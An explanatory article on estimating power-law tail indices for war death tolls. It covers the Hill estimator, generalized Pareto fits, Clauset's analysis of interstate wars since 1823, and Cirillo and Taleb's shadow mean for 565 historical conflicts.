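# Tail index estimates at or below one for war deaths, epidemic deaths and cyber losses

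## Tail indices, infinite means and how they are estimated

A tail index is a number that describes how quickly events become rarer as they grow larger. Some quantities barely need one. Adult heights stay within about a factor of two of the average, so the average describes nearly everybody. Deaths in wars, deaths in epidemics and losses from cyber incidents vary far more: most events are small, and a handful are thousands of times larger than the rest. Statisticians often model the upper end of such data with a power law, in which the probability that an event exceeds size x is roughly

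P(X > x) ≈ C · x^(−α)

for large x. Here C is a constant and α (alpha) is the tail index. With α = 2, an event ten times as large is a hundred times as rare. With α = 1 it is ten times as rare, and with α = 0.5 only about three times.

A smaller tail index means a heavier tail, and a distribution with an index of one or less has no finite mean. Several published estimates for wars, epidemics and cyber incidents lie in that range. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects similar figures for other hazards: 0.6 to 0.7 for accidents at nuclear power plants, 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses and about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in the Canadian province of Alberta. Insurers use expected losses to set premiums, and governments use them to decide how much to spend on preparation, but a model with an index of one or less has no finite expected loss.

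### The Pareto distribution and its mean

The simplest distribution with a power-law tail bears the name of the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who proposed it for incomes in the 1890s. It starts at a threshold u, and above u

P(X > x) = (u/x)^α.

Real data seldom follow this formula over their whole range, so analysts choose a threshold and fit the formula only to events above it. They call those events the tail.

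The average comes from an integral. Take u = 1. The density (the probability per unit of size) is then α·x^(−α−1), and the average is the integral of x times the density. It helps to stop the integral at some large size M and see what happens as M grows:

∫ from 1 to M of x · α·x^(−α−1) dx = α · (M^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α)

If α = 2, M^(1−α) is 1/M, which approaches zero as M grows, so the average approaches 2. Events up to size 1,000 contribute 1.998 of that. For any α above one, the limit is α/(α − 1) times the threshold, or 11 times the threshold when α = 1.1.

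If α = 0.6, the exponent 1 − α is positive, so M^0.4 keeps growing as M does. The integral is 22 when it includes events up to a thousand, 375 up to a million, and nearly 6,000 up to a billion. At exactly α = 1 the integral becomes the natural logarithm of M, which also grows without limit, but slowly (6.9 at a thousand, 13.8 at a million).

A simple calculation can produce a distribution with an infinite mean. Chen and Wang's example is to pick a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and take its reciprocal. The result exceeds x with probability 1/x, so its tail index is one and its mean is infinite.

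Real losses have a maximum, since no epidemic can kill more people than are alive and the world holds a finite amount of money. "Infinite mean" therefore describes the fitted model over the range of sizes observed so far. Cirillo and Taleb (2015) impose a maximum loss to convert such a fit into a finite average, the "shadow mean", in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*.

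### Three notations for one quantity

Papers report the tail index in three forms. Some give α itself. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest events, uses a shape parameter ξ (xi), equal to 1/α. Many power-law papers give the exponent of the density, which is α + 1 because differentiating x^(−α) lowers the power by one. These papers often call this exponent α too.

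Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, measured wars from 1816 to 1980 by battle deaths per 10,000 people in the warring nations and reported a density exponent of 1.7 with an uncertainty of 0.2.

| Notation | Relation to the tail index | Mean is infinite when | War fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail index α | α | α ≤ 1 | 0.7 |
| Shape parameter ξ | 1/α | ξ ≥ 1 | 1.43 |
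| Density exponent | α + 1 | exponent ≤ 2 | 1.7 |

The 1.7 is a density exponent, so the tail index is 0.7 and the mean is infinite. Mistaking 1.7 for the tail index would give wars above the threshold a finite mean of about 2.4 times the threshold. The range of 1.5 to 1.9 in the density exponent corresponds to 0.5 to 0.9 in the tail index, and to 2.0 down to 1.1 in ξ. Charpentier and Flachaire (2019) note in *Pareto models for risk management* that several textbooks call ξ the "tail index". Here, α denotes the tail index throughout.

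### What an infinite mean does to a record of events

The average size of any list of past events is finite, but if the underlying distribution has an infinite mean, that average tends to keep rising as the list grows instead of settling at a fixed value.

Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, estimates the typical size of the largest of n events as roughly the size that one event in n exceeds. The probability that an event exceeds x times the threshold is (1/x)^α, and setting this equal to 1/n gives x = n^(1/α). At α = 0.6 the exponent 1/α is 1.67, so the typical largest event becomes about 46 times larger with each tenfold increase in the number of events. It is around 2,150 times the threshold among a hundred events and around 100,000 times the threshold among a thousand.

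When α is below one, the largest event remains a sizeable part of the total however long the record becomes. Charpentier and Flachaire cite a theorem that the ratio of the largest loss to the sum of all losses shrinks to zero only if the mean is finite. At α = 0.6, a tenfold increase in the number of events therefore raises both the largest event and the total by a factor of about 46, and the average by a factor of about 4.6. For any α below one, the average grows with the number of events n as n^(1/α − 1), without limit.

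These are typical values, and individual records scatter widely around them. Charpentier and Flachaire derive the limiting distribution of the largest event. At α = 0.6, that distribution puts the largest event between 0.16 and 141 times n^(1/α) in nine records out of ten, a nearly 900-fold spread. At α = 2 the spread is less than eightfold. With α = 0.6, two historians with equally long and equally accurate records of the same process could therefore report averages that differ by a factor of a hundred without either making a mistake. Newman concludes that the average of one sample is not a reliable guide to the next.

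Insurers pool many independent risks because this normally makes the total loss more predictable. Chen and Wang describe a result showing that, for independent Pareto losses with a tail index of one or less, spreading a fixed exposure across several of them instead raises the probability of exceeding any given loss.

### The Hill estimator

Most estimates of tail indices for catastrophes come from one of three methods. The oldest, which Hill published in 1975, needs only logarithms. *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* (2026) lists later proofs about it, including Mason's 1982 proof that the estimate converges on the true value as data accumulate.

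The idea rests on a property of the Pareto distribution. Divide each loss by the threshold and take the natural logarithm. The probability that this log-ratio exceeds t is the probability that the loss exceeds u·e^t, which is e^(−αt). That is an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. To estimate α, then, average the log-ratios and take the reciprocal:

α̂ = 1 / [average of ln(loss/threshold) over the k tail events]

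An exponential distribution's standard deviation equals its mean, so the standard error of the estimate (the typical size of its sampling error) is about α/√k.

For example, five losses of 2, 3, 5, 20 and 100 above a threshold of 1 have logarithms of 0.69, 1.10, 1.61, 3.00 and 4.61, which average 2.20. The tail index estimate is 1/2.20, or about 0.45, with a standard error of 0.45/√5, or about 0.20. Without the loss of 100, the logarithms average 1.60 and the estimate rises to about 0.63, an increase of almost one standard error.

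The plain average of the losses changes much more, falling from 26 to 7.5. If the largest loss had been 1,000 instead of 100, the average would have been 206, while Hill's estimate would have fallen only to 0.38. Using logarithms reduces the effect of a single enormous or badly measured event.

The standard error also determines how many tail events are needed to place an index below one. The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. That interval excludes one only with at least 62 tail events if the estimate is 0.8, and at least 312 if it is 0.9.

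Those counts assume that the tail is Pareto above the chosen threshold, but the formula produces an index whether or not it is. *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions* (2012) points out that the data enter the calculation only through their geometric mean, so any sample with the same geometric mean yields the same index. Five identical losses of 9.03 would also give 0.45, although they show no sign of a heavy tail.

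A subtler failure is more worrying because it can make a finite mean look infinite. Consider losses that start at 1 and exceed x with probability 16/(x + 3)². The 3 hardly matters for large x, so the tail index is 2, and the mean is 5. With the threshold at 1, Hill's formula converges on 0.88, and collecting more losses does not correct the error. A threshold of 30 gives 1.88, close to the true value, but only about 1.5% of the losses lie above 30. For this reason, Charpentier and Flachaire call the estimator "dangerous to use" for tails that are only approximately Pareto.

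Analysts usually respond by computing the estimate for many values of k, plotting the results in a Hill plot, and reading the index off a stretch where the curve is flat. For the Alberta wildfire costs, Chen and Wang show a stable stretch near the top 5% of the data, at 0.847. Some data sets have no flat stretch. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) notes that the method can also mislead when events are few or depend on one another.

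### The generalized Pareto fit

The trouble in that last example came from the 3 in x + 3, and extreme value theory has a way of allowing for it. Subtract the threshold from each tail event to get its excess, y. A theorem of Pickands, Balkema and de Haan from the mid-1970s shows that for most heavy-tailed distributions, the excesses approach a single family as the threshold rises. This is the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD):

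P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

The shape ξ is again 1/α, and β is a separate scale. When β equals ξ times the threshold, the formula reduces to the plain Pareto distribution. Hill's method in effect assumes this equality. The GPD leaves β free, so it can fit 16/(x + 3)² exactly, with ξ = 0.5.

Fitting the generalized Pareto distribution means choosing a threshold, computing the excesses over it, and finding the values of ξ and β that make those excesses most probable (maximum likelihood). The tail index is 1/ξ.

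On the five losses above, the excesses are 1, 2, 4, 19 and 99, and the best-fitting GPD has ξ of about 1.20 and β of about 5.4. That is a tail index of 0.83, against Hill's 0.45 from the same losses and threshold. Without the largest loss, ξ falls to about 0.31, which gives a tail index above three and a finite mean. Four events are too few to fit two parameters reliably, but the direction of the effect carries over to real data. The GPD's extra parameter also makes its estimate less precise. In large samples the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, compared with ξ/√k for Hill's method, so at ξ = 1 the GPD's standard error is twice as large. Charpentier and Flachaire found the same trade-off in simulations of approximately Pareto tails, where the GPD fitted better than Hill's method but had very wide confidence intervals.

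A standard check on a GPD fit is to plot the average excess over each possible threshold, which should form a straight line if the GPD holds. Chen and Wang warn that the plot is uninformative when the mean is infinite, because the average excess then does not exist.

### The Clauset–Shalizi–Newman procedure

Clauset and colleagues wrote for scientists who had been plotting histograms on logarithmic axes and drawing a line through the points. To show how inaccurate this can be, they simulated 10,000 values with a true tail index of 1.5. A least-squares line through an ordinary histogram gave 0.39, which would imply an infinite mean, while maximum likelihood gave 1.50. Their estimator is Hill's plus one, because they estimate the density exponent, which is one more than the tail index. Its standard error is the same as Hill's.

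They added a rule for choosing the threshold and two tests of the fit. The rule tries each observed value as the threshold and estimates the index from the events above it. It then measures the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between the cumulative distribution of those events and that of the fitted power law, and selects the threshold with the smallest distance. A threshold that is too low includes events that do not follow the power law and biases the index, while one that is too high discards good data. In their simulations the rule worked well with about 1,000 events in the tail, many more than a catalogue of wars contains.

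Choosing the threshold from the data adds uncertainty that α/√k leaves out. Clauset and colleagues suggest measuring it by resampling the data set with replacement many times and repeating the whole estimate on each copy. This is probably why their war fit has an uncertainty of 0.2, while α/√k gives 0.08 for the 70 wars above the threshold.

The fitted power law may still describe the data poorly, so they test it by simulation. They generate a few thousand artificial data sets, drawing values above the threshold from the fitted power law and resampling the real data below it. They fit each set in the same way, including the threshold search, and compute its Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. The p-value is the share of artificial sets with a larger distance than the real data. If it is 0.1 or less, they reject the power law. A high p-value is therefore the favourable outcome, the reverse of the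 usual convention, but it is weak evidence when data are few. With 100 observations or fewer, the test could not reject a power law even for data they had drawn from other distributions.

A power law can pass the test even if another distribution fits the data just as well. The last step therefore compares it with alternatives such as the exponential and the log-normal, which has a finite mean and describes quantities whose logarithms are normally distributed. For each alternative, Clauset and colleagues compute the logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods. A positive value favours the power law and a negative value favours the alternative, but only if the value is too far from zero to be due to chance, and often it is not. Of the 24 data sets they examined, 17 passed the simulation test, but only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*, had no plausible alternative to the power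 law. They could exclude the log-normal for only one of the 24, the sizes of files sent over the web.

As Clauset and colleagues note, curves that are indistinguishable within the data can diverge sharply at larger sizes. The choice between two such curves can therefore matter enormously for events larger than any on record, though it may hardly matter for describing events of the sizes already seen.

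## Battle deaths in wars between states since 1823

The English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson collected figures on what he called deadly quarrels, from homicides to world wars. He claimed of the wars of 1820 to 1945, as Clauset (2019) restates it in modern terms in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, that the sizes of wars follow a power law and that new wars begin at random, with the same probability every year. Together, the two claims form a simple model that can be tested against a list of wars.

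In *Modeling the size of wars* (2003), the political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman estimated a tail index for interstate wars from 1820 to 1997. He used the Correlates of War data, a standard academic list that includes only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. He plotted the share of wars above each size on logarithmic axes and fitted a straight line, whose slope gave a tail index of about 0.41. At that value, wars at least ten times as deadly would be only about 2.6 times as rare. The points lay very close to the line, but a close fit on such axes is poor evidence for a power law. The line also ran through the smaller wars, where the curve is flatter, and this probably lowered his estimate.

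### Clauset's estimate from 95 wars

Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, applied the Clauset–Shalizi–Newman procedure to the 95 interstate wars in the Correlates of War data that began between 1823 and 2003. He measured the size of a war by its battle deaths. These exclude civilians and people who died later from the war's indirect effects, but historians can count them more reliably.

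Battle deaths per war range from 1,000, the minimum for inclusion, to 16,634,907 in the Second World War, about 2,100 times the median of 7,900.

The procedure selected a threshold of 7,061 battle deaths, which left 51 wars in the tail. Their density exponent is 1.53, with a standard error of 0.07, so the tail index is about 0.53 (ξ is about 1.9), more than six standard errors below one. For 51 wars, α/√k also gives 0.07, so the standard error probably omits the uncertainty from choosing the threshold. Even if the true error were twice as large, the index would still be more than three standard errors below one.

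With an index of 0.53, about one in 61 wars above the threshold would have at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, so that war's size is not an anomaly. The typical largest of 51 such wars would have about 12 million battle deaths by the n^(1/α) rule, not far below the Second World War's 16.6 million.

The average is much less stable. Wars up to the size of the Second World War contribute about 300,000 deaths to the average of the fitted distribution above the threshold. Including wars up to ten times as large triples this contribution to about 900,000.

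The power-law form of the tail is less certain than its index. The fit passed the simulation test with a p-value of 0.78, far above the rejection level of 0.1, but the test has little power with only 51 wars. In *War size distribution*, González-Val (2015) ran the same procedure on data from the Correlates of War and the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, for several periods. He found moderate support for a power law and could not reject the log-normal, which has a finite mean. The record is therefore strong evidence that a few wars were far deadlier than the rest, but much weaker evidence that the mean is infinite.

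The earlier war fit, which gave a tail index of 0.7, adjusted deaths for population, but Clauset uses absolute numbers in his own study. He argues that dividing by world population assumes that a war in Yemen would become deadlier if Canada's population doubled. He accepts that population has some effect on the size of wars, though probably not a simple one. Both measures give a tail index below one.

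### Has the process changed since 1945?

An index estimated from wars since 1823 describes future wars only if the process that generates them has stayed the same. Richardson's model assumes that it has, a property statisticians call stationarity. The main reason to doubt this assumption is the scarcity of large wars since 1945, which historians call the long peace.

Clauset first tested whether wars began at a constant rate. They began 1.91 years apart on average, with gaps of up to 18 years. The test did not reject a constant rate, but the p-value of 0.13 was only just above the rejection level.

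A large war here is one in the top quarter of the list, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years. Ten of those began between 1914 and 1939. Five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

To see whether chance could produce this pattern, Clauset simulated many histories that kept the real starting years of all 95 wars but gave each war a size picked at random from the historical list, with repeats allowed. This removes any link between a war's date and its size. In 62% of the simulated histories, there was a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars. About 11% contained a violent stretch like that of 1914 to 1939, with ten or more large wars in 27 years or less. He concluded that neither pattern requires a change in the underlying process.

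The 62% is high partly because a quiet stretch anywhere in the 181 years counts. A narrower calculation uses only the 38 interstate wars since 1946 in the Correlates of War data. If each had a one-in-four chance of being large, the expected number of large wars would be nine or ten, and the chance of five or fewer would be about 6%. That is suggestive but misses the conventional 5% level. It probably also overstates the evidence for a change, because scholars chose 1945 as the dividing line after they had noticed the peace.

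Clauset then estimated how long the peace would have to last to count as a statistically significant change. He simulated wars beyond 2003 at the historical rate and compared them with a future in which large wars continue to arrive every 12.8 years. It would take about 100 more years before 95% of the simulated histories contained more large wars than that future. The 2018 paper gives a range of 100 to 140 years. Even if no large war occurred anywhere after 2003, the peace would become statistically significant only a few decades sooner. In Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he added that a model with information on where wars took place, who fought them and why might detect a change sooner.

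Large wars after 1940 occurred at half the earlier rate, but Clauset's test would need another century of data to distinguish that drop from chance, because 95 wars contain little information about change. The test's failure to detect a change is therefore weak evidence that none happened. Clauset accepts that the process may have changed but argues that the change cannot have been dramatic.

He uses the stationary model to estimate a 0.43 probability of at least one war as large as the Second World War within a century. The fitted tail index seems to play no part in this figure, since the historical frequency of such wars gives nearly the same result. One of the 95 wars in the record was that large, and at one new war every 1.91 years, a century would have about 52 wars. The chance that at least one of them is that large is 1 − (94/95)^52, or roughly 0.42. Sizes drawn from the historical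 list also can never exceed the largest war on it, whereas the fitted power law assigns a substantial probability to larger ones.

In *Statistical sightings of better angels* (2020), Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård found more change than Clauset did. They searched the same kind of battle-death series for a date when the distribution shifted, and the most likely date was 1950, after which wars tended to be smaller. They modelled the sizes of all the wars, while Clauset's power law covers only those above 7,061 deaths. This gives their method more data, but most wars in the series are small or middling, and whether the mean is finite depends on the largest. The five large wars since 1940 are too few to show whether the tail index has risen above one.

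*Only the Dead*, a 2019 book by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, examines how often states start conflicts with one another. He found that the rate rose in some periods and fell in others, and told National Geographic that there was "no clear trend in one direction or another" (*Study Challenges Theory Modern Nations Are Less Warlike*). According to the Mershon Center's *What's Preventing Next World War*, he thought that international orders, such as the Western liberal order, mostly keep the peace among their own members but raise the chance of war with rival orders. He also warned that wars much larger than any in history could easily happen.

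The psychologist Steven Pinker, whose book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* argues that violence has declined, objected that Braumoeller counted minor uses of force together with major wars. He argued that a cruise missile strike on Sudan carries far less risk of escalation than an invasion of Iraq.

Mark Harrison and Nikolaus Wolf reported that wars between states were becoming more frequent, and Gleditsch and Pickering (2014) replied that they were becoming less frequent. The trend is hard to establish partly because it depends on the choice of denominator. Some analysts divide the number of wars by the number of pairs of countries that could fight. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of countries, so, as Clauset points out, this rate falls as new states appear even if wars are as common as before.

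The last war in Clauset's data began in 2003. NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* (2026) reports that Uppsala researchers counted eight conflicts between states in 2025, twice as many as the year before and the most since their records began in 1946. The count includes conflicts with as few as 25 deaths a year, so some of the eight may fall well short of the 1,000 deaths required for the Correlates of War list. Russia's war against Ukraine, by contrast, is far above Clauset's threshold for a large war.

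If the process has been stationary, it has stayed so while populations, weapons and the number of states changed enormously. Clauset calls this a "profound mystery" and suggests it could be a coincidence. Wars among European powers became rarer as wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia became more common, and the two changes may have cancelled out in the global total.

### Events within a single war

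Deaths in single events within a war, such as clashes, air strikes and massacres, have a much lighter tail than the death totals of whole wars. Abdou and Johnson (2026), in *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria*, analysed every event with at least one recorded death in ACLED, a public database of conflict events. Their data start in January 2023 and end in September 2025 for Yemen and August 2025 for Syria. They divided each conflict into periods at major turning points, such as the US strikes on Yemen's Ras Isa terminal, and fitted a power law to each period with the Clauset–Shalizi–Newman method.

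| What counts as one observation | Density exponent | Tail index | Mean of the fitted power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| An interstate war, 1823–2003 | 1.53 | 0.53 | Infinite |
| An event in Yemen, five periods, 2023–2025 | 2.48 to 3.50 | 1.48 to 2.50 | Finite |
| An event in Syria, four periods, 2024–2025 | 2.59 to 3.50 | 1.59 to 2.50 | Finite |

The tail was heaviest in Yemen between April and July 2025, and even there the 95% interval for the tail index, 1.28 to 1.66, was above one.

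Abdou and Johnson interpret the estimates with a theory that Johnson and others first published in 2005. In this theory, fighters gather in clusters that sometimes merge and sometimes scatter when they sense danger. If the number of deaths in an event is proportional to the size of the cluster involved, and clusters of each size form at the same rate as they disappear, then deaths per event follow a power law with a density exponent of 2.5. The exponent can fall to 1.5 if large clusters are unusually robust, as in a conventional army, and rise to 3.5 if they are fragile, as in a guerrilla war. In both countries the estimates moved toward 2.5 during the most violent months of 2025. Abdou and Johnson tentatively suggest that a falling exponent could give early warning of escalation.

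This is a weak test of the theory, because almost all published estimates for conflicts lie between 1.5 and 3.5, including Clauset's 1.53 for whole wars. The fits for Yemen are also poor. The largest gap between the fitted curve and the data is 65 percentage points in the last period and about 30 in three others. The fits for Syria are closer, with gaps of 9 to 28 points. Abdou and Johnson chose not to compare the power law with other distributions because casualty reports are too rough and often rounded to figures such as 20 or 50. The tail indices for single periods are therefore uncertain, particularly for Yemen.

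A war's death toll is the sum of the deaths in its events. If events have a tail index above one, their mean is finite, and if they are also independent, the toll can have an infinite mean only if the number of events per war does too. Events within a war are not independent, since one offensive leads to another, but the conclusion is similar. For whole wars to have an infinite mean, they must differ enormously in how many events they contain, or some must become far more intense than others. The comparison between events and whole wars is imperfect, because the conflicts in Yemen and Syria are largely internal and Clauset's list contains only wars between states.

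### Escalation from one year to the next

In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) used the yearly death tolls of conflicts from 1946 to 2008 to look for the source of these differences. A war can become large because it starts with intense fighting, lasts a long time, or intensifies. They measured intensification by dividing each year's battle deaths by the previous year's, a ratio they call an escalation factor. A factor of 2 means that deaths doubled, and a factor of 0.5 means that they halved.

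In civil wars, 44% of the factors were exactly 1, partly because the data set often divides a multi-year total evenly over the years. The remaining factors were distributed almost symmetrically, so a tenfold rise was about as likely as a tenfold fall. In any year, a war had about a 10% chance of roughly doubling in intensity and a 1% chance of becoming ten or more times as intense. The upper tail of the factors has a density exponent of about 2.1, which corresponds to a tail index of about 1.1.

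Civil wars tended to become less intense once they passed about 500 battle deaths a year, while wars between states showed no such tendency. Civil wars also tend to be smaller, with a median of 684 battle deaths since 1946, and Clauset, Walter and colleagues conclude that civil war sizes do not follow Richardson's power law. States can raise taxes, conscript soldiers and draw in allies, which may explain why their wars can keep growing.

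They then tested whether escalation could account for the sizes of whole wars. For each simulated civil war, they picked a duration and a first-year death toll from the historical records, then multiplied the toll each year by a randomly chosen escalation factor. The simulated sizes closely matched the historical distribution. When they removed escalation and multiplied the first year's deaths by the duration, they got too few civil wars with between 1,000 and 100,000 battle deaths.

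There is less evidence on wars between states because the yearly data cover only 18 interstate wars that lasted more than one year. Clauset, Walter and colleagues therefore modeled these wars with the escalation factors of civil wars, leaving out the tendency to calm down, and multiplied the first-year death tolls of civil wars by 20. A model without escalation produced no wars as large as the biggest on record. The civil-war factors came close but produced somewhat too few of the very largest wars. A version with faster escalation matched best. They describe it in the main text as two factors per year and in the supplement as the square of a single factor.

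Squaring a quantity halves its tail index, so squaring yearly factors with an index of about 1.1 would give an index of about 0.55, close to the 0.53 for whole wars. The match may therefore come largely from that modelling choice, and the model does not independently predict an infinite mean. The 2025 text describes escalation as both necessary and sufficient to explain how wars become large. In the abstract of the version that *Science Advances* published in August 2026, Clauset, Walter and colleagues more cautiously call it a "plausible mechanism" for Richardson's law.

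Escalation is also consistent with either a power law or a log-normal distribution. Repeated multiplication by random factors tends to produce a log-normal distribution if every war lasts equally long, and it can produce a heavier tail if durations vary. González-Val similarly concluded from the growth rates of battle deaths that random growth could generate either distribution.

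## Deaths in 565 conflicts over two thousand years

Clauset's list of 95 wars begins in 1823 and leaves out civil wars and civilian deaths. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) assembled a much broader list of 565 conflicts with more than 3,000 deaths each, from Boudica's revolt against the Romans in 60 AD to the war against Islamic State. They counted both soldiers and civilians, and included mass killings under Stalin and Mao to keep the list comparable with earlier work on violence. Their figures come from encyclopedias, histories and the website Necrometrics, which they checked against the works it cites.

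Cirillo and Taleb, in *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, a paper for a Nobel symposium, give a median of 40,000 deaths per conflict and an average of 1.07 million. The Second World War, at 73 million in their middle estimate, accounts for about 12% of all deaths in the 565 conflicts.

They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the raw death tolls and to tolls rescaled to the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion. Rescaling multiplies each toll by 7.2 billion and divides it by the number of people alive at the time. The Second World War's 73 million deaths become 228 million. The estimated 38 million deaths in the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period, when the world held about 200 million people, become 1.35 billion.

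| Data | Threshold (deaths) | Shape ξ | Standard error | Tail index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 25,000 | 1.4985 | 0.1233 | 0.67 |
| Rescaled to 2015 population | 145,000 | 1.5868 | 0.1265 | 0.63 |

The raw estimate is about four standard errors above ξ = 1, where the mean becomes infinite. With the slightly larger standard error of 0.137 from the large-sample formula, it is still 3.6 standard errors above. The 95% interval for the raw tail index is roughly 0.57 to 0.80. Clauset's estimate of 0.53 for wars between states is a little lower, but the difference is within the sampling error of the two estimates.

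The threshold is unusually low, leaving 331 conflicts in the tail, or 58.6% of the list. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge that most applications of extreme value theory use the top 5% or less. They take the good fit (a p-value of 0.37) as a sign that nearly the whole distribution is heavy-tailed. A low threshold makes the estimate of the index more precise, but that estimate then comes mostly from conflicts with tens or hundreds of thousands of deaths, while the mean depends on the few with tens of millions.

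### Three checks on the death tolls

Historians' figures for old wars are rough, and many wars left no record. Cirillo and Taleb ran three checks to see whether these problems could overturn their result.

In the first, they randomly removed up to 10% of the conflicts above the threshold and refitted the distribution, repeating this 100,000 times. The shape stayed well above one in more than 99% of the runs. It fell below one only when most of the removed conflicts were among the very largest, such as the world wars.

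The second was a bootstrap, in which they drew 100,000 new lists from the original with repeats allowed. Fewer than 0.5% of these gave a shape parameter of one or less. The bootstrap measures only sampling error.

For the third, they picked a random death toll for each conflict between its lowest and highest estimates. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China run from 8 to 36 million. The high figure is based on a drop in the tax census, which may partly reflect the loss of the officials who did the counting. The tail index hardly moved, staying between about 0.56 and 0.68 in the symposium paper's plot of 100,000 such alternative histories.

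Misstating one conflict's deaths by a factor of 4.5 changes the logarithm of its toll by 1.5. Spread over 331 conflicts, this changes the average log-ratio in Hill's method by less than 0.005. If historians had understated every toll by the same factor, the index would not change at all.

The range of published estimates is a poor measure of uncertainty, however. It runs from 36 to 40 million deaths for the Three Kingdoms and from 48 to 85 million for the Second World War, yet a third-century death toll cannot be known more precisely than one from the 1940s. The range for the Three Kingdoms is probably narrow because later writers copied a few old figures.

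All three checks also change the list at random, so they cannot detect errors that run in one direction, of which missing wars are the clearest case. Of the 565 conflicts, 504 date from after 1500, or about one a year, compared with one every 25 years before that. Cirillo and Taleb attribute the difference to gaps in the record. They argue that historians are unlikely to have overlooked a war with a million deaths, so the missing conflicts mostly lie outside the top 10 or 20%. But their fit uses the top 59%, and if small wars are missing from the record while large ones remain, the tail looks heavier than it was.

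By a rough calculation with Hill's formula, a true index of exactly one would produce an estimate of 0.67 if historians had recorded every war more than ten times the threshold but missed about 73% of the wars between the threshold and that size. Gaps that large are quite possible for antiquity but much less plausible since 1500, and Cirillo and Taleb's fits for the later period still give tail indices of 0.71 on raw data and 0.68 on rescaled data. They also write that their results would hold with a third of the data missing, though the removal test they describe stops at a tenth.

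Another such error comes from how historians group battles into wars. Historians count the Mongol invasions as anywhere from 12 to 55 conflicts. Cirillo and Taleb say they split any conflict longer than 25 years, yet the published excerpt of their data lists the Three Kingdoms as a single 60-year event. That entry accounts for almost a quarter of the rescaled deaths above the threshold. Without it, the average rescaled toll would drop from 17.7 million to about 13.7 million.

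Resampling also cannot show whether rescaling is right. Rescaling has little effect on the tail index, but it changes which conflict ranks as the worst. The Second World War's raw death toll was nearly twice that of the Three Kingdoms wars, but its rescaled toll was about a sixth of theirs. Cirillo and Taleb have doubts about rescaling and used it mainly so that others could compare their results with Pinker's.

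### Under-reported deaths in modern wars

Recent tolls can be just as uncertain as older ones. *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars* (Vesco, Randahl and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison in which estimates of excess deaths in Bosnia between 1992 and 1995 range from 25,000 to 329,000. For Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, the range is 75,000 to 2.2 million, so the highest estimate is 29 times the lowest. For the An Lushan rebellion in Cirillo and Taleb's data, it is 4.5 times the lowest.

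Some deaths are missing because no source mentions the event. Vesco and colleagues cite a study which found that international news reported only 28.5% of the deadly attacks that insurgents started in Afghanistan in 2008. In other cases a source reports the event but gives the wrong number of deaths, which is the error they tried to measure.

Vesco and colleagues surveyed 13 of the people who compile the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's records. They gave the compilers a recorded number of deaths, such as 13, asked how likely the true number was to lie in each of several ranges, and fitted probability distributions to the answers. The compilers believed that most records were too low, by a percentage that shrinks as events get larger. They estimated that an event recorded with one death had about two on average, and one recorded with 100 had about 130. Above roughly 23,000, they thought the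 records were slightly too high. Part of the shortfall comes from the coding rules, under which a news report of "many" deaths is recorded as three.

These are the beliefs of experienced staff, and nobody has checked them against graves or death registers. If the same pattern held for whole conflicts, correcting for it would raise small tolls proportionally more than large ones and make the tail slightly lighter, though hardly at all above 25,000 deaths. But a conflict's toll is the sum of many events, so deaths are probably undercounted more in a war of small ambushes than in an equally deadly war of large battles. Even so, errors by a factor of two are small compared with tolls that differ by a factor of thousands. Under-reporting therefore has little effect on the tail index unless it depends strongly on size, though it is a serious problem for estimating the toll of any one war.

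### The shadow mean, step by step

The method for computing a shadow mean comes from *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*. It requires a maximum H and a minimum L. For wars, Cirillo and Taleb set H at the world population of 7.2 billion, and L here is the threshold of 145,000 rescaled deaths.

The first step stretches the scale until the maximum lies at infinity. Each toll y becomes a "dual" value z:

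z = L − H · ln[(H − y)/(H − L)]

When y is far below H, the dual value z is almost equal to y. For the Second World War, y is 228 million and z is 231 million. For the Three Kingdoms wars, y is 1.35 billion and z is 1.50 billion. The gap grows as y approaches H, so z would be 5 billion for a war that killed half of humanity and 33 billion for one that killed 99%.

The second step fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the dual values. The shape is 1.5915, nearly the same as the 1.5868 for the untransformed data, because no recorded war came close to the maximum.

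The third step returns to real deaths. If w is the excess of the dual value over L, the real toll is

y = H − (H − L) · e^(−w/H)

The average of a positive quantity equals the area under the curve that gives the probability of exceeding each size. On the dual scale this area is infinite, since ξ is above one. On the real scale, each extra step in w adds fewer and fewer deaths, by a factor of about e^(−w/H), and the area becomes finite:

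mean = L + (1 − L/H) · ∫ from 0 to ∞ of e^(−w/H) · (1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ) dw

Here σ is the scale of the fitted distribution (the β of the earlier formula). With α = 1/ξ and k = σ/H, the integral has a closed form:

mean = L + (H − L) · e^(αk) · (αk)^α · Γ(1 − α, αk)

Γ(s, x) is the upper incomplete gamma function, the integral of t^(s−1)·e^(−t) from x to infinity.

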